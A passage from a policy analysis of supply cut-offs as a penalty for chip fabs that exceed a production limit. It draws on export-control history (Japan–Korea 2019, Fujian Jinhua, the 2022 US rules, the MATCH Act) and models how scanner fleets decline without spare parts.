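South Korea's imports of hydrogen fluoride from Taiwan rose by an estimated 144 per cent and those from the United States by 282 per cent. But in 2018 it had bought only $9.1 million worth from Taiwan and $600,000 from the United States, against $73 million from Japan, so these increases could have replaced only part of the lost Japanese supply. Japan's exports of the acid to the United States nearly doubled, so some may have reached South Korea through the United States.

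Domestic firms supplied part of the rest. ETNews reports that SoulBrain doubled its planned production of high-purity liquid hydrogen fluoride and that SK Materials succeeded in making the high-purity gas. But South Korea imported more resist from Japan in 2020 than in 2019.

No South Korean fab appears to have stopped production. Makioka and Zhang found no clear break in the country's chip exports, and they report that South Korean firms' domestic production rose after the controls. Chipmakers can sell from stock for a while, so a brief slowdown could be missing from the export figures, but a long stoppage would have shown up.

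Japan relaxed the rules in stages. *Japan Partly Removes Restrictions on Photoresists Exports to South Korea* (Shilov, 2019) reported that in December 2019 Japan again allowed three-year bulk licences for resist but kept the other two materials under the stricter rules. The controls ended in March 2023, according to *Japan*, an entry in Global Trade Alert's database of trade measures.

The case is evidence of how buyers behave when one country partly restricts supply. They stock up, buy the same company's product from another country and, where the chemistry is simple enough, learn to make their own. Because shipments continued, the case doesn't show how soon a fab would stop if it received nothing. Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory-chip maker that reportedly ran out of imported materials under US controls, came closer to being cut off completely.

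### The neon shortage of 2022

Chipmakers lost a far larger share of their neon supply in 2022, when Russia's invasion shut down Ingas and Cryoin, two Ukrainian companies that purified roughly half of the world's chip-grade neon. The gas in a DUV laser is mostly neon. Prices rose steeply, but fabs kept running on their stocks and on neon from other countries, and some recycled the gas.

Neon is an element and doesn't degrade, so a fab can store it for years and use sufficiently pure gas from any supplier. Resist has a limited shelf life, and a fab can't readily replace one supplier's product with another's. The neon shortage is a good reason not to base a penalty on simple gases, but it is weak evidence of how a fab would cope without resist.

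### Has Japan cut off resist to China?

In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested that Japan might intervene militarily if China attacked Taiwan. As relations worsened, rumours spread that Japan was restricting resist exports to China. TrendForce relayed a report that Shin-Etsu and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo had paused deliveries of ArF resist to some Chinese fabs.

A less dramatic explanation in the same report was that Shin-Etsu was short of capacity for KrF resist, which older scanners use, and had limited supplies to smaller Chinese customers. Chinese social media users claimed that Canon and Nikon had also stopped shipping resist, but those companies make lithography machines, not resist.

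Japan had announced no ban. According to 自由財經, its chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said that as far as he knew, Japan's trade controls had not changed in this way. In January 2026 China banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to Japan, and DW (2026) reported that Tokyo had not yet announced any retaliation. Japan does not appear to have officially restricted resist since then.

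China has acted openly against a Japanese chip material. AP reports that in September 2026 it began to demand cash deposits of up to 99.2 per cent on imports of Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas that fabs use to deposit thin films. Beijing says Japanese firms were selling the gas at unfairly low prices and harming Chinese industry.

The rumours caused alarm because China would struggle to replace Japanese resist. It makes about 5 per cent of the KrF resist it needs and almost none of the ArF resist. It aims to make 40 per cent of all the resist it needs by 2026, up from about 10 per cent in 2024. Even if it succeeds, much of that will probably be older types, which would not help a fab making AI chips.

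### Do materials act faster than parts?

Withholding parts probably works faster than withholding materials against a fab that hasn't prepared. The fab would probably soon run short of droplet generators, which last only about a month, but it might have enough resist for weeks or months.

Inspectors who knew a fab's stock of resist and how many wafers it was processing could work out roughly when the resist would run out, because each layer on a wafer takes a known amount. They couldn't do that for a scanner part, which may fail tomorrow or last twice as long as expected. They would also have to allow for rationing. If AI chips used half of the fab's resist and phone processors used the other half, the operator could stop making phone processors and make the stock last twice as long, provided it didn't expire first.

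An operator who has stockpiled can probably keep running longer after a cut-off of parts than after a cut-off of resist. Spare parts generally keep for years, so a large enough stock could keep the scanners going for a long time, if ASML had been willing to sell that many and the fab could install them. The operator can store only about six to nine months' worth of resist, or somewhat more if old bottles still work. A cut-off of resist therefore makes the most sense as a backstop. It may take effect later than a cut-off of parts, but stockpiling can delay it only for a limited time.

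Smuggling could weaken that backstop. If a fab used two millilitres of resist per wafer for each of fifteen EUV layers, and processed 11,000 wafers a month, it would need 330 litres a month, which would fit in a van. Scanner modules are bulkier and easier to identify, and they come from a single company that knows which machine each one is for.

Still, a front company could hardly order a resist that only one fab uses without making the supplier suspicious. More likely, another plant of the same chipmaker that runs the same process would order extra and pass it on. The supplier knows how much that plant normally buys, so it could spot and report an unexplained increase. This would be harder if the plant had built up a surplus before the cut-off, which is one reason an agreement might limit stocks at every fab.

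## What happened to Chinese fabs when service was restricted?

No government seems to have ever cut a working advanced fab off from all its foreign suppliers at once. The United States came closest in 2018, when it blacklisted the memory-chip maker Fujian Jinhua, which was still fitting out its plant. Within a few months the plant was close to stopping. Since 2022 the United States has also withheld American support from much larger Chinese fabs, which have kept running and even grown.

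### Fujian Jinhua

China's central government and the province of Fujian founded Jinhua in 2016 to make DRAM, the working memory of phones and computers. Bloomberg's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China’s Tech Ambitions* reports that in late 2018 its $6 billion plant had about 1,000 staff and a pilot line producing 5,000 wafers a month, about 8 per cent of the 60,000 planned for full production. The plant was due to start full production within months. The Taiwanese chipmaker UMC was developing the memory technology with Jinhua, and engineers from ASML and KLA were on site to advise on the machines.

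At the end of October 2018 the US Commerce Department put Jinhua on its Entity List, which meant nobody could supply it with American goods or technology without a licence. The Justice Department also charged Jinhua and UMC with stealing trade secrets from Micron, an American maker of memory chips.

Applied Materials' staff left Jinhua on the day of the ban. KLA and Lam Research recalled their engineers too, and ASML pulled out within days, abandoning work on a second production line. Many of Jinhua's employees found out only after the engineers had gone. ASML declined to discuss the customer, so its reasons aren't public. ASML is Dutch, but its scanners contain American parts, which gave it a legal reason to be careful.

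Jinhua's pilot line kept running at first. Some weeks after the ban, the company still intended to keep producing, trucks were still bringing in chemicals, and the Chinese toolmaker NAURA was still delivering machines. But expansion had stopped, and the land set aside for a second plant was empty.

Jinhua next ran short of materials. Early in 2019, Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban* relayed a Financial Times report that the company would halt production by March, four to five months after the ban, because its imported materials were running out. The report doesn't identify the materials, but the timing is plausible for a plant relying on existing stocks.

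Those four to five months can't be applied to a large fab. A five-month supply at 5,000 wafers a month is enough for 25,000 wafers, and the finished plant would have used that much in less than two weeks. A full-size plant would have kept more in stock, but nobody knows how much more.

Jinhua's case is hard to interpret because it also lost UMC's help. UMC suspended its work for Jinhua on 31 October and later dissolved the team that was developing the memory. Silicon UK reports that more than 200 of the roughly 300 engineers UMC had sent to Jinhua went back to Taiwan, most of them within two months. The same article cites another report that Jinhua abandoned DRAM because it lost that team. A fab without a finished process has little to make, so Jinhua might have stopped even with ample supplies and the toolmakers' engineers still on site. The criminal charges probably also made it harder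 to find new partners.

The plant survived. UMC pleaded guilty in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. Jinhua went to trial, and a US judge acquitted it in February 2024, though this did not by itself lift the export restrictions. Late that year, Korean press reports named Jinhua among the Chinese firms selling an older type of DRAM at very low prices. If those reports are right, the fab lost almost all its foreign support, stopped or nearly stopped production, and was back as a minor producer about six years after the ban. How it recovered is poorly documented.

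### The American withdrawal of 2022

In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted people as well as goods. It required "US persons" (American citizens, permanent residents and companies) to get a licence before helping Chinese fabs make advanced chips. The rule applied to fabs making logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, DRAM at 18 nanometres and below, or flash memory (which keeps data when the power is off) with at least 128 layers. It covered production lines at SMIC and at YMTC, China's main flash memory maker. CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, was close to the threshold, so it is less clear how much support it lost.

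YMTC's first days under the restrictions resembled Jinhua's. The Wall Street Journal reported that KLA and Lam Research had stopped supporting machines already installed at YMTC and had paused installing new ones. ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. According to the Financial Times, YMTC also asked American employees in important technical jobs to leave. In December 2022 the Commerce Department put YMTC on the Entity List, and TrendForce warned that the company might have to leave the market for advanced flash memory by 2024.

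YMTC stayed in the flash market. Its 232-layer flash, among the most advanced anywhere at the time, appeared in a retail product weeks after the rule took effect. Chips take months to make, so that first batch isn't evidence of the rule's effect, but YMTC was still releasing new generations of flash in 2025. The company did suffer. Reports of large job cuts and delays to its second plant again suggest that restrictions hurt growth first.

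SMIC also kept operating. In August 2023 Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, launched a phone with a seven-nanometre-class processor that SMIC had made. By SMIC's own figures, its total capacity grew by about a third between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024. Most of that capacity is for older chips, which the rule didn't cover, so the total is weak evidence about the advanced lines. CXMT's output at least doubled over the same two years, according to industry estimates.

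These fabs held up much better than Jinhua partly because they lost only some of their support. ChinaTalk's June 2026 analysis, *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, explains that KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials are barred from servicing machines in advanced Chinese fabs, while ASML and Tokyo Electron are still allowed to. The 2022 rule applied to ASML's American employees, but ASML could send others. The fabs therefore lost help with many of their etching, deposition and inspection tools but kept it for their scanners, which are the hardest machines to maintain.

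The fabs were also buying new machines rapidly. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece by amuse on X, cites a congressional investigation which found that five leading American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers raised their equipment sales to Chinese state-owned companies from $9.5 billion in 2022 to $26.2 billion in 2024. A company that adds machines this quickly can raise its total output even if its older machines are breaking down more often. So growth in wafers or revenue doesn't show that the existing machines were unharmed.

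Poor service may also have reduced the number of working chips. It may be part of the reason for SMIC's low yields at five nanometres, but the lack of EUV lithography is enough to explain them.

In May 2025 SMIC told investors that an incident during annual maintenance, together with problems in newly installed equipment, had hurt its yield, and that it expected revenue to fall by 4 to 6 per cent in the following quarter. This is the one hint that the restrictions disrupted maintenance, and it is weak evidence because SMIC did not blame missing foreign support and such incidents also happen in fabs that have it. It does show that one bad maintenance period can cost a large chipmaker several per cent of its sales.

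### The Dutch licences and the forecasts for 2025

The American rule did not cover ASML's scanners, so the United States put pressure on the Netherlands. The Dutch government already required a licence to export the better immersion DUV scanners. In September 2024 it took over licensing of two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, from the United States. ASML also needed Dutch permission to send spare parts and software updates for controlled scanners in China.

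The Netherlands seemed about to go further. *ASML faces more restrictions in China* (van Gerven, 2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Dutch government would not renew ASML's licences to service and supply parts for its best immersion scanners in China. The licences were due to expire at the end of 2024. Washington had reportedly threatened to stop the servicing under its foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to foreign-made goods that depend on US technology. News coverage included forecasts that some scanners could stop working as early as 2025.

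Those forecasts remain untested because ASML's service did not end. In June 2026, ChinaTalk reported that the Netherlands and Japan still let their companies service machines in Chinese fabs, including types they could no longer sell there. There seems to be no public list of the service licences the Dutch government has granted or refused, so it may have refused some for particular fabs or parts. But a general stop seems unlikely, because members of Congress later tried to ban this service.

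Continued service also helps explain how SMIC kept making seven-nanometre-class chips. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that SMIC's seven-nanometre lines make wide use of ASML's NXT:2000i-class immersion scanners and a comparable Nikon model. SMIC already had the scanners, and multi-patterning allowed it to make the chips without EUV. Because ASML's engineers and parts were still available, there was no particular reason for the machines to stop. SMIC's success is therefore almost no evidence of how long a scanner can run without its maker's support.

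Some experts suggest that all the affected machines would be out of action within a year of losing ASML and Tokyo Electron, according to ChinaTalk. ChinaTalk itself doubts that the fabs would stop, mainly because most of the engineers are locals who could stay and work for the fabs. Experience since 2022 doesn't settle the question, because ASML and Tokyo Electron never left.

### Licences to run a fab but not expand it

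The October 2022 rule would also have cut off the large fabs in China that belong to Samsung and SK Hynix, the two big South Korean memory makers. The United States first exempted the two companies for a year and then, in October 2023, gave them open-ended permission to bring in American equipment.

In August 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw this permission at the end of the year. It intended to license what the companies needed to run their existing fabs, but nothing that would add capacity or upgrade the technology. Shortly before the change took effect, it reportedly approved their equipment imports for 2026 under an annual licence. Neither company appears to have lost output.

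These licences are a milder measure than a service cut-off. They show that a government can try to separate the support that keeps a fab running from the support that helps it expand, though the two overlap in practice. For example, when a part wears out, the toolmaker may have only a newer version that makes the machine faster.

The licences also resemble a loose production limit. They restrict the number and quality of the machines in a fab but not how the fab uses them, so an operator could still raise output by reducing downtime, or switch existing lines to a different product.

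In April 2026 the United States took a narrower step against Hua Hong, a large Chinese contract chipmaker, by sending letters to its suppliers. The Commerce Department can use such letters to tell a company that certain exports now need a licence, without first writing a general rule, so it can quickly restrict supplies to one chipmaker. It isn't clear whether the letters have affected Hua Hong's output. Hua Hong is best known for older types of chip, so even a clear effect would be only indirect evidence about an AI chip fab.

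### The MATCH Act

A bill now close to passing in the US Congress would bring ASML's and Tokyo Electron's service in China under American control. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, dates from 2 April 2026, and senators introduced a companion bill that month. The act would give allied governments a fixed time to adopt controls as strict as the American ones. If they don't, the United States would impose its own controls on their companies.

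The versions of the bill differ in their waiting periods and in how strictly they treat service. Representative Michael Baumgartner, the bill's sponsor, offered a rewritten text before the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, 2026). The terms of the Senate version come from Zhang (2026), *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, and from the opinion piece by amuse on X.

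| | House bill as introduced | House rewrite of April 2026 | Senate version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to act | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| Longest possible extension | 90 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| Service at listed Chinese fabs | Needs a licence, with a policy of refusing it | Needs a licence | Needs a licence, with a policy of refusing it |
| Companies singled out | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC | Includes SMIC, Huawei and YMTC |

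Both House texts define service broadly, to include installation, calibration, repair, testing, diagnosis, software updates, troubleshooting and advice on a fab's process, whether in person or remote. They also include training and passing on good maintenance practice. This would close a loophole in which a toolmaker withdraws its engineers but teaches the fab's own staff to take over.

A separate provision covers spare parts, and in the rewrite it is stricter than the one on service. If allies don't act, the United States would prohibit them from exporting any "applicable item" to the listed fabs. That term covers foreign products with any controlled American content, and products containing chips made with American technology. Almost any machine part with electronics in it would probably qualify. So an ASML engineer might get a licence to visit a fab while ASML is barred from exporting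 the part needed for the repair.

The rewrite also restricts some machines wherever they are in China. Exporters would need a licence to ship equipment that no Chinese company can match in quality and volume, and the United States would normally refuse it. Servicing that equipment would also require a licence. Existing fabs that foreign companies own and run would be exempt, including Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese plants as long as they stayed under Korean ownership and control.

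The deadlines give a fab a long warning. In the earlier example, an operator making 50,000 extra chips a month would make about 250,000 in 150 days. Under the House rewrite, with its full extension, it would make about 500,000 in 300 days. It could also use the time to stockpile equipment. To guard against this, the rewrite would require officials who wanted an extension to describe what they had done to prevent stockpiling. The wait is long because the United States would still have to win over its allies. An agreement on chip production could secure their support before anyone broke a limit.

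The House committee further amended the rewritten text of the MATCH Act and approved it by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April 2026, according to BillTrack50. The Act then became part of a wider fight over the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. In July, the senators managing the defence bill included the Act in a package of amendments, as Rocco reports in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*. Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing denounced the move. By November, the Dutch foreign minister was openly trying to stop the Act.

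The MATCH Act still gained support. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the House leaders of both parties backed adding chip restrictions to the final defence bill. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include the MATCH Act in the bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. As of 4 December 2026, the act was not yet law. Congress had not released the bill's final text, and both chambers still had to pass the bill before the president could sign it.

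The negotiators have softened the part on service. Eastland reports that ASML and other toolmakers would need American permission to service restricted machines, but that the Act would no longer ban them from doing so. This sounds like the House rewrite, which requires a licence but doesn't tell officials to refuse it. However, the rewrite also requires officials to certify that they review service applications by the same standard as exports, which is a presumption of denial. Permission could be rare if the final text keeps that clause, but without it the Act might change little for a fab that the Commerce Department is content to leave running.

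Even if the Act passes in December, it will be some time before there is evidence of how machines run without service. If it is signed in the second half of the month, the deadline would fall in the second half of May 2027 on the Senate's timetable, or of August on the House's, not counting any extension. The fabs would then start using up whatever they had stored.

### Running fabs and unfinished fabs

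When the installers left Jinhua, the plant lost the means to produce eleven-twelfths of its planned output, which was supposed to come from machines that weren't yet delivered or working. A new scanner needs its maker's engineers to assemble it, calibrate it, match it to the fab's other machines and get it through its acceptance test. Stocks of parts and chemicals can't replace that work. SMIC and YMTC, by contrast, already had working machines, processes that produced chips, and staff who had run both for years.

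The cases show that withdrawing the American toolmakers' support alone is too weak to stop a running fab, at least one that can still get its scanners serviced and buy new machines from elsewhere. SMIC and YMTC kept ASML and Tokyo Electron. Jinhua's fab was unfinished, but it also suffered a much more complete cut-off, losing ASML, the American toolmakers and its technology partner at almost the same time. The cases therefore don't quite show that running fabs withstand a cut-off better than unfinished ones. A running fab that lost everything might stop within months too.

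How well a service cutoff would enforce a production limit depends largely on how the operator makes the extra chips. If it needs new machines, its position is something like Jinhua's, and suppliers could block the expansion almost immediately by refusing to install them. If it only moves existing lines from phone processors to AI chips, everything it needs is already in place. Its position is then closer to SMIC's, and the penalty would take effect only as machines wear and parts and materials run short.

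Suppliers can withdraw quickly. Applied Materials left Jinhua in a day and ASML within days, and in 2022 the American companies took about a week to pull back from YMTC. In both cases the American companies were under an order from their own government and needed no help from China to obey it. But output may not fall as quickly as the engineers leave, and there is not yet evidence from a running fab of how long it would take.

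## How fast would a cut-off fab's output fall?

Published estimates suggest that immersion DUV scanners would suffer serious damage about a year after losing ASML's support. There seems to be no published figure for EUV scanners. All the estimates are judgements, because no running fab has yet lost every supplier.

### The published estimates

Two Washington think tanks have published the estimate that DUV tools need maintenance about every six months, but it comes from a single expert in chip manufacturing. CNAS's commentary *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) attributes the interval to this expert, whom it doesn't name. The American Enterprise Institute cites only that commentary when it uses the interval to argue for a ban on service in China.

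The Hardwareluxx and ChinaTalk estimates probably overlap too, because Hardwareluxx summarises an article by someone who posts as @lithos_graphein, apparently the engineer who wrote for ChinaTalk as Lithos Graphien. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) gives a third estimate without a source, and there doesn't seem to be one elsewhere. The oldest forecast is from Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China*, which covered the reported Dutch plan to let ASML's licences lapse at the end of 2024.

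| Source | Expected effect on immersion DUV scanners in China |
|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware | Advanced scanners might stop working in 2025, within a year of losing service |
| Lithos Graphien | Scanners would run "well into 2025 and perhaps beyond", then eventually stop for lack of parts |
| CNAS | A year without maintenance would significantly degrade the fleet |
| IO+ | Yields would be falling within 12 to 18 months |
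| Hardwareluxx | Production would not stop at once, and nobody knows how long it could last |

These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because they describe different stages of decline. A scanner doesn't stop working as soon as it misses its six-monthly service. A fleet could miss its first service after six months, then print more defective chips and lose its first few scanners by around the end of the year. In that case, every row of the table would be roughly right.

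Lithos Graphien based the forecast on how rarely immersion scanners need maintenance or parts, but also thought Chinese fabs might stockpile parts in the four months before the licences lapsed. Output might fall sooner at a fab that had no warning.

The closest thing to an estimate for EUV scanners comes from unnamed people cited in the Taipei Times (2024), who said the scanners "quickly stop working" without ASML's spare parts but gave no number. They were discussing a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, so they may have had a reason to stress how useless the machines would be to an invader. Gilli and colleagues write that yield, output and reliability can deteriorate rapidly once an EUV scanner leaves its tolerances, but they don't estimate how soon that would happen without ASML.

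### A model of spares and failures

A simple model can show what the speed of decline depends on. All its inputs are assumptions, chosen as round numbers:

- The fab has 20 scanners, and its output is proportional to the number still running.
- Each scanner has two critical failures a year on average, at random times. A critical failure stops the scanner until someone replaces a part.
- The fab has 20 spare parts when the cut-off begins, and any part can fix any failure.
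- The fab gets no new parts and can't repair broken ones, but its own technicians can fit a spare.

Two failures a year is probably an overestimate for an immersion DUV scanner and an underestimate for an EUV scanner. A fab that hasn't prepared may have fewer than twenty spares, because ASML keeps parts in its own continental and local warehouses, according to *Plans for the perfect pit stop*, an article in Eindhoven University of Technology's Cursor. Some spares may also not work, since ASML's parts sometimes arrive broken, according to University of Twente's *ASML increasing predictability*.

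A fab with 20 scanners that each fail twice a year has 40 failures a year, so 20 spares last six months. It loses no output until they run out.

After that, each failure permanently removes a scanner from use. The number still running after another *t* years is 20 × e^(−2t), which halves every ln 2 ÷ 2 = 0.35 years, or about four months. The fab loses fewer scanners each month because fewer are left to fail. It has ten scanners about ten months after the cut-off and seven at the end of the year.

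The first half of the year yields 20 × 0.5 = 10 scanner-years of work. The second half yields 20 × (1 − e^(−1)) ÷ 2 = 6.3. The total is 16.3 out of a possible 20, so the fab loses about 18 per cent of its output in the first year.

Manufacturers face a similar problem when they stop making a product but still have to repair it for customers. *End-of-Life Inventory Management Problem* (2021) describes how they hold spare parts for long periods and can use an outside source as a back-up if the stock runs out. A cut-off fab would also look for an outside source. At 40 failures a year, every ten parts it smuggled in would delay the decline by three months.

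### Taking parts from dead scanners

The fab could also strip its retired scanners for parts. Many of their components are replaceable by design, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*. Suppose also that each retired scanner yields four usable parts. The first failure after the spares run out retires a scanner, its four parts fix the next four failures, and the failure after that retires another scanner.

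If the fab can reuse parts, it loses a scanner in only one failure out of five, so the rate of loss falls from 2 to 0.4 per scanner per year. Capacity then halves every ln 2 ÷ 0.4 = 1.73 years, or about 21 months. At the end of the first year, 16 scanners are still running, and the fab has lost about 5 per cent of that year's output. In the second year it loses about a third of its output, compared with 84 per cent if it can't reuse parts.

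Cannibalisation works best when there are many similar machines, as there are in China. The Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that 270 of the 343 immersion scanners Chinese chipmakers have accumulated are of one type, the NXT:1980i (Tom's Hardware, *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*). Lithos Graphien adds that export-controlled models share most of their spare parts with uncontrolled ones. Unused scanners are also a good source of fresh parts, and IO+ reports that CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. If an agreement cut off only one Chinese fab, the others could keep it supplied with parts for a long time.

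A fab that lost support for its EUV scanners would find few others to strip for parts. ASML had shipped just over 200 by May 2024, according to the Taipei Times, and many belong to companies in other countries that would have little reason to help.

### Other stocks and failure rates

The results depend heavily on how many spares the fab has and how fast it uses them. With *N* scanners, *f* failures per scanner per year and *S* spares, the stock lasts *S* ÷ (*N* × *f*) years. *N* is 20 throughout the table.

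| Failures per scanner per year | Spares at cut-off | Stock lasts | First-year loss without cannibalisation | First-year loss with cannibalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 months | 57% | 18% |
| 2 | 10 | 3 months | 36% | 10% |
| 2 | 20 | 6 months | 18% | 5% |
| 2 | 40 | 12 months | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 20 | 3 months | 51% | 19% |
| 1 | 20 | 12 months | 0% | 0% |

An operator who doubles the stock to 40 spare parts loses no output in the first year. A fab with no spares loses more than half of that year's output, unless it can take parts from its broken scanners. Over the first year, this cannibalisation preserves about as much output as a stock of 20 spare parts would.

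In the last row, the decline starts after a year and capacity then halves in about eight months if the fab doesn't cannibalise tools for parts. That is close to the published estimates for DUV, but it doesn't confirm them because the inputs are guesses.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, a scanner is as likely to fail in one month as in any other. Researchers often make this assumption about spare parts, but *Dedicated maintenance and repair shop control for spare parts networks* (2023) points out that it tends to fit real demand poorly. For particle accelerators, *Reliability Considerations for the Operation of Large Accelerator User Facilities* (2016) uses a formula in which a part's chance of failure can change with age. If scanner parts become more likely to fail as they age, a fab that bought its machines together could run for a long time with few failures and then have many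 within weeks. Several months with few failures after a cut-off would therefore not prove that the penalty was ineffective. Parts from retired scanners would also tend to fail sooner than new ones because of their age.

The model also treats all spares as interchangeable, but a fab with a full storeroom could still lose the use of a scanner because it lacked one particular part. If every scanner needs that part regularly, the whole fleet stops when the part runs out.

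The EUV droplet generator could be such a part. Generators lasted about 700 hours on average in 2019, and at that rate 20 scanners would use about 20 a month. A stock of 20 would last one month, and the last scanner would stop about a month later. Over the year, the fab would produce roughly six weeks' worth of normal output, a loss of almost 90 per cent. If generators now last three times as long, the loss would still be more than 60 per cent. Cannibalising stopped scanners wouldn't help much, because they would have stopped for lack of a working generator.

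This is probably the best argument that a cut-off would work much faster on EUV than on DUV. The argument fails if the fab can refurbish old generators or has a large stock of new ones. The fab would need 120 generators to run for six months if they lasted only as long as they did in 2019.

Falling yield could reduce output by more than the loss of scanners alone would. Chris Mack of the semiconductor firm Fractilia explains in Tom's Hardware's *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* that overlay errors and process variations accumulate when a fab uses four masks in place of one. If poor calibration reduced the share of working chips from 80 to 60 per cent, the fab would lose a quarter of its output even with all 20 scanners running.

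A fab can only produce as fast as its slowest type of machine allows. If the scanners are at 80 per cent of capacity but the etchers are at 50 per cent, the fab runs at about 50 per cent. But if a fab needs only 18 of its 20 scanners to keep the other machines busy, it can lose two without losing output. Fabs usually try to keep scanners busy because they cost so much, so spare scanner capacity is probably small.

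Machines also stop for reasons other than broken parts. *Solving Dual Sourcing Problems with Supply Mode Dependent Failure Rates* (2024) cites a survey in which failures of critical parts accounted for 45 per cent of reported unplanned downtime. The figure isn't specific to scanners, but it suggests that a cut-off fab would also have many stoppages that spare parts can't fix, and would have to deal with them without ASML's engineers.

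Most of these omissions make the model overestimate the cut-off fab's output. The main exception is that the fab may learn to repair its broken parts, which would make output fall more slowly than the model predicts.

### Chips made during the delay

In the running example, the fab is allowed to make 10,000 wafers of AI chips a month but makes 11,000, which gives it 50,000 extra chips a month. If its spares last six months, it makes 300,000 extra chips before it loses a scanner. If each chip were as powerful as an H100, that would be enough for almost 19,000 clusters of 16, the size above which the draft treaty would monitor them. This total excludes any extra chips the fab made before inspectors caught it.

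Once the spares run out, the fab's output falls back to its limit when it has lost one-eleventh of its capacity. This takes about 17 days without cannibalisation, by which time the fab has made about 314,000 extra chips. With cannibalisation, it takes nearly three months and the total is about 370,000.

Over the whole year, the fab makes 5.4 million AI chips without cannibalisation and 6.3 million with it, compared with the 6 million it was allowed. Even without cannibalisation, an operator in a hurry might break the limit, because the extra chips come before the shortfall.

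These totals are for a fab that cuts all its products equally. An operator who wanted AI chips would cut phone processors first. If AI chips took half of the scanner time, the fab could keep making 11,000 AI chip wafers a month until it had lost half its scanners. Without cannibalisation, that would take about ten months and the fab would make about 510,000 extra chips. With cannibalisation, it would take about 27 months and the fab would make about 1.3 million extra chips.

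Even one scanner that keeps running can matter. According to the American Enterprise Institute's figures, an immersion DUV scanner can make at most 2.4 million passes a year, and a wafer of seven-nanometre chips needs roughly 90 to 120 passes. A scanner that kept running for six more months could therefore print at most 10,000 to 13,000 wafers, about one month's production in the example.

Remote disabling, if ASML can do it, would avoid most of this delay. It would also leave chips already in production unfinished. A chip can take up to four months to make, so a fab that starts 11,000 wafers a month may have as many as 44,000 in production, enough for 2.2 million chips. A fab that lost only the suppliers' engineers and deliveries could finish nearly all of these wafers while its spares lasted. If ASML switched off the EUV scanners, the fab could finish only the wafers that had already been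 through their last EUV step. An operator who disconnected the scanners in time would avoid this, and the suppliers would have to wait for the spares to run out.

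## Can a fab learn to keep its machines running alone?

A fab that has run immersion DUV scanners for years could probably keep many of them going without ASML for a year or two, though they would print worse over time. Keeping EUV scanners running without support would be much harder, mainly because there is almost nowhere else to get the parts.

In the model of spares and failures, the fab's technicians could fit a spare part but never make or repair one. Real fabs can also train their own staff, hire the maker's former engineers, bring in outside repair firms, hoard parts, buy used machines and pay local companies to copy what they can't buy. Chinese companies have done all of these to some extent since 2022, but ASML was still servicing their scanners, so none of these methods has had to keep a fleet running without that help.

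### Finding people who can do the repairs

Toolmakers teach their customers a lot in the normal course of business. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that before October 2022 American toolmakers could help Chinese fabs install, repair and troubleshoot machines for advanced chips. Industry sources told CSIS that some toolmakers also did contract research on their customers' most advanced processes. A Chinese fab would therefore start with some knowledge, and Hardwareluxx writes that Chinese fabs already have trained staff and their own maintenance procedures.

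Fabs can also hire people who used to work for the toolmaker. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a drive to recruit chip experts abroad that China began in 2019. Signing bonuses started at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and came with subsidies for buying a home. Recently retired, Chinese-born ASML engineers were prime targets because they know a lot and are less tied to the company. Some recruits received identity cards in false names. One recruit was Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology.

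Bonuses of $700,000 each for twenty engineers would total $14 million, less than a sixth of the price of one immersion scanner (about $90 million). ASML can do little to stop such hires. It binds former employees to confidentiality, but European privacy law limits how far it can track them. In 2019 it won $845 million in a trade-secrets case against a former engineer, who then filed for bankruptcy and, according to court documents, still works in Beijing with government support.

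Those recruits went to a laboratory that was trying to build a scanner. A cut-off fab might have an easier task, since it could approach the ASML engineers who had serviced its machines. Many of them are local, as ChinaTalk pointed out about China, and may not want to move abroad. The suppliers could order them to stop work but couldn't easily stop them from resigning and joining the fab.

Outside repair firms are a third source of labour, and they have done more than routine repairs in China. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines* summarises a Financial Times investigation into how SMIC and other chipmakers improved scanners they already owned. Independent engineers, some of them former lithography specialists, installed and calibrated replacement wafer stages, sensors, optical parts and control systems. ASML could not legally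 have done this work. Fudzilla, a technology news site that covered the same investigation, reports that the rules bar ASML from improving a scanner's overlay or from raising its speed by more than one per cent.

Replacing a wafer stage and getting the machine to print accurately again is harder than most maintenance, so these upgrades are the best evidence that outsiders can work on ASML's scanners. The evidence is still limited, because the reports don't give the number of scanners upgraded or the number of failures, and because ASML could still provide basic maintenance on those machines. If an independent engineer got stuck, the fab could presumably call ASML about ordinary faults.

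### Finding parts

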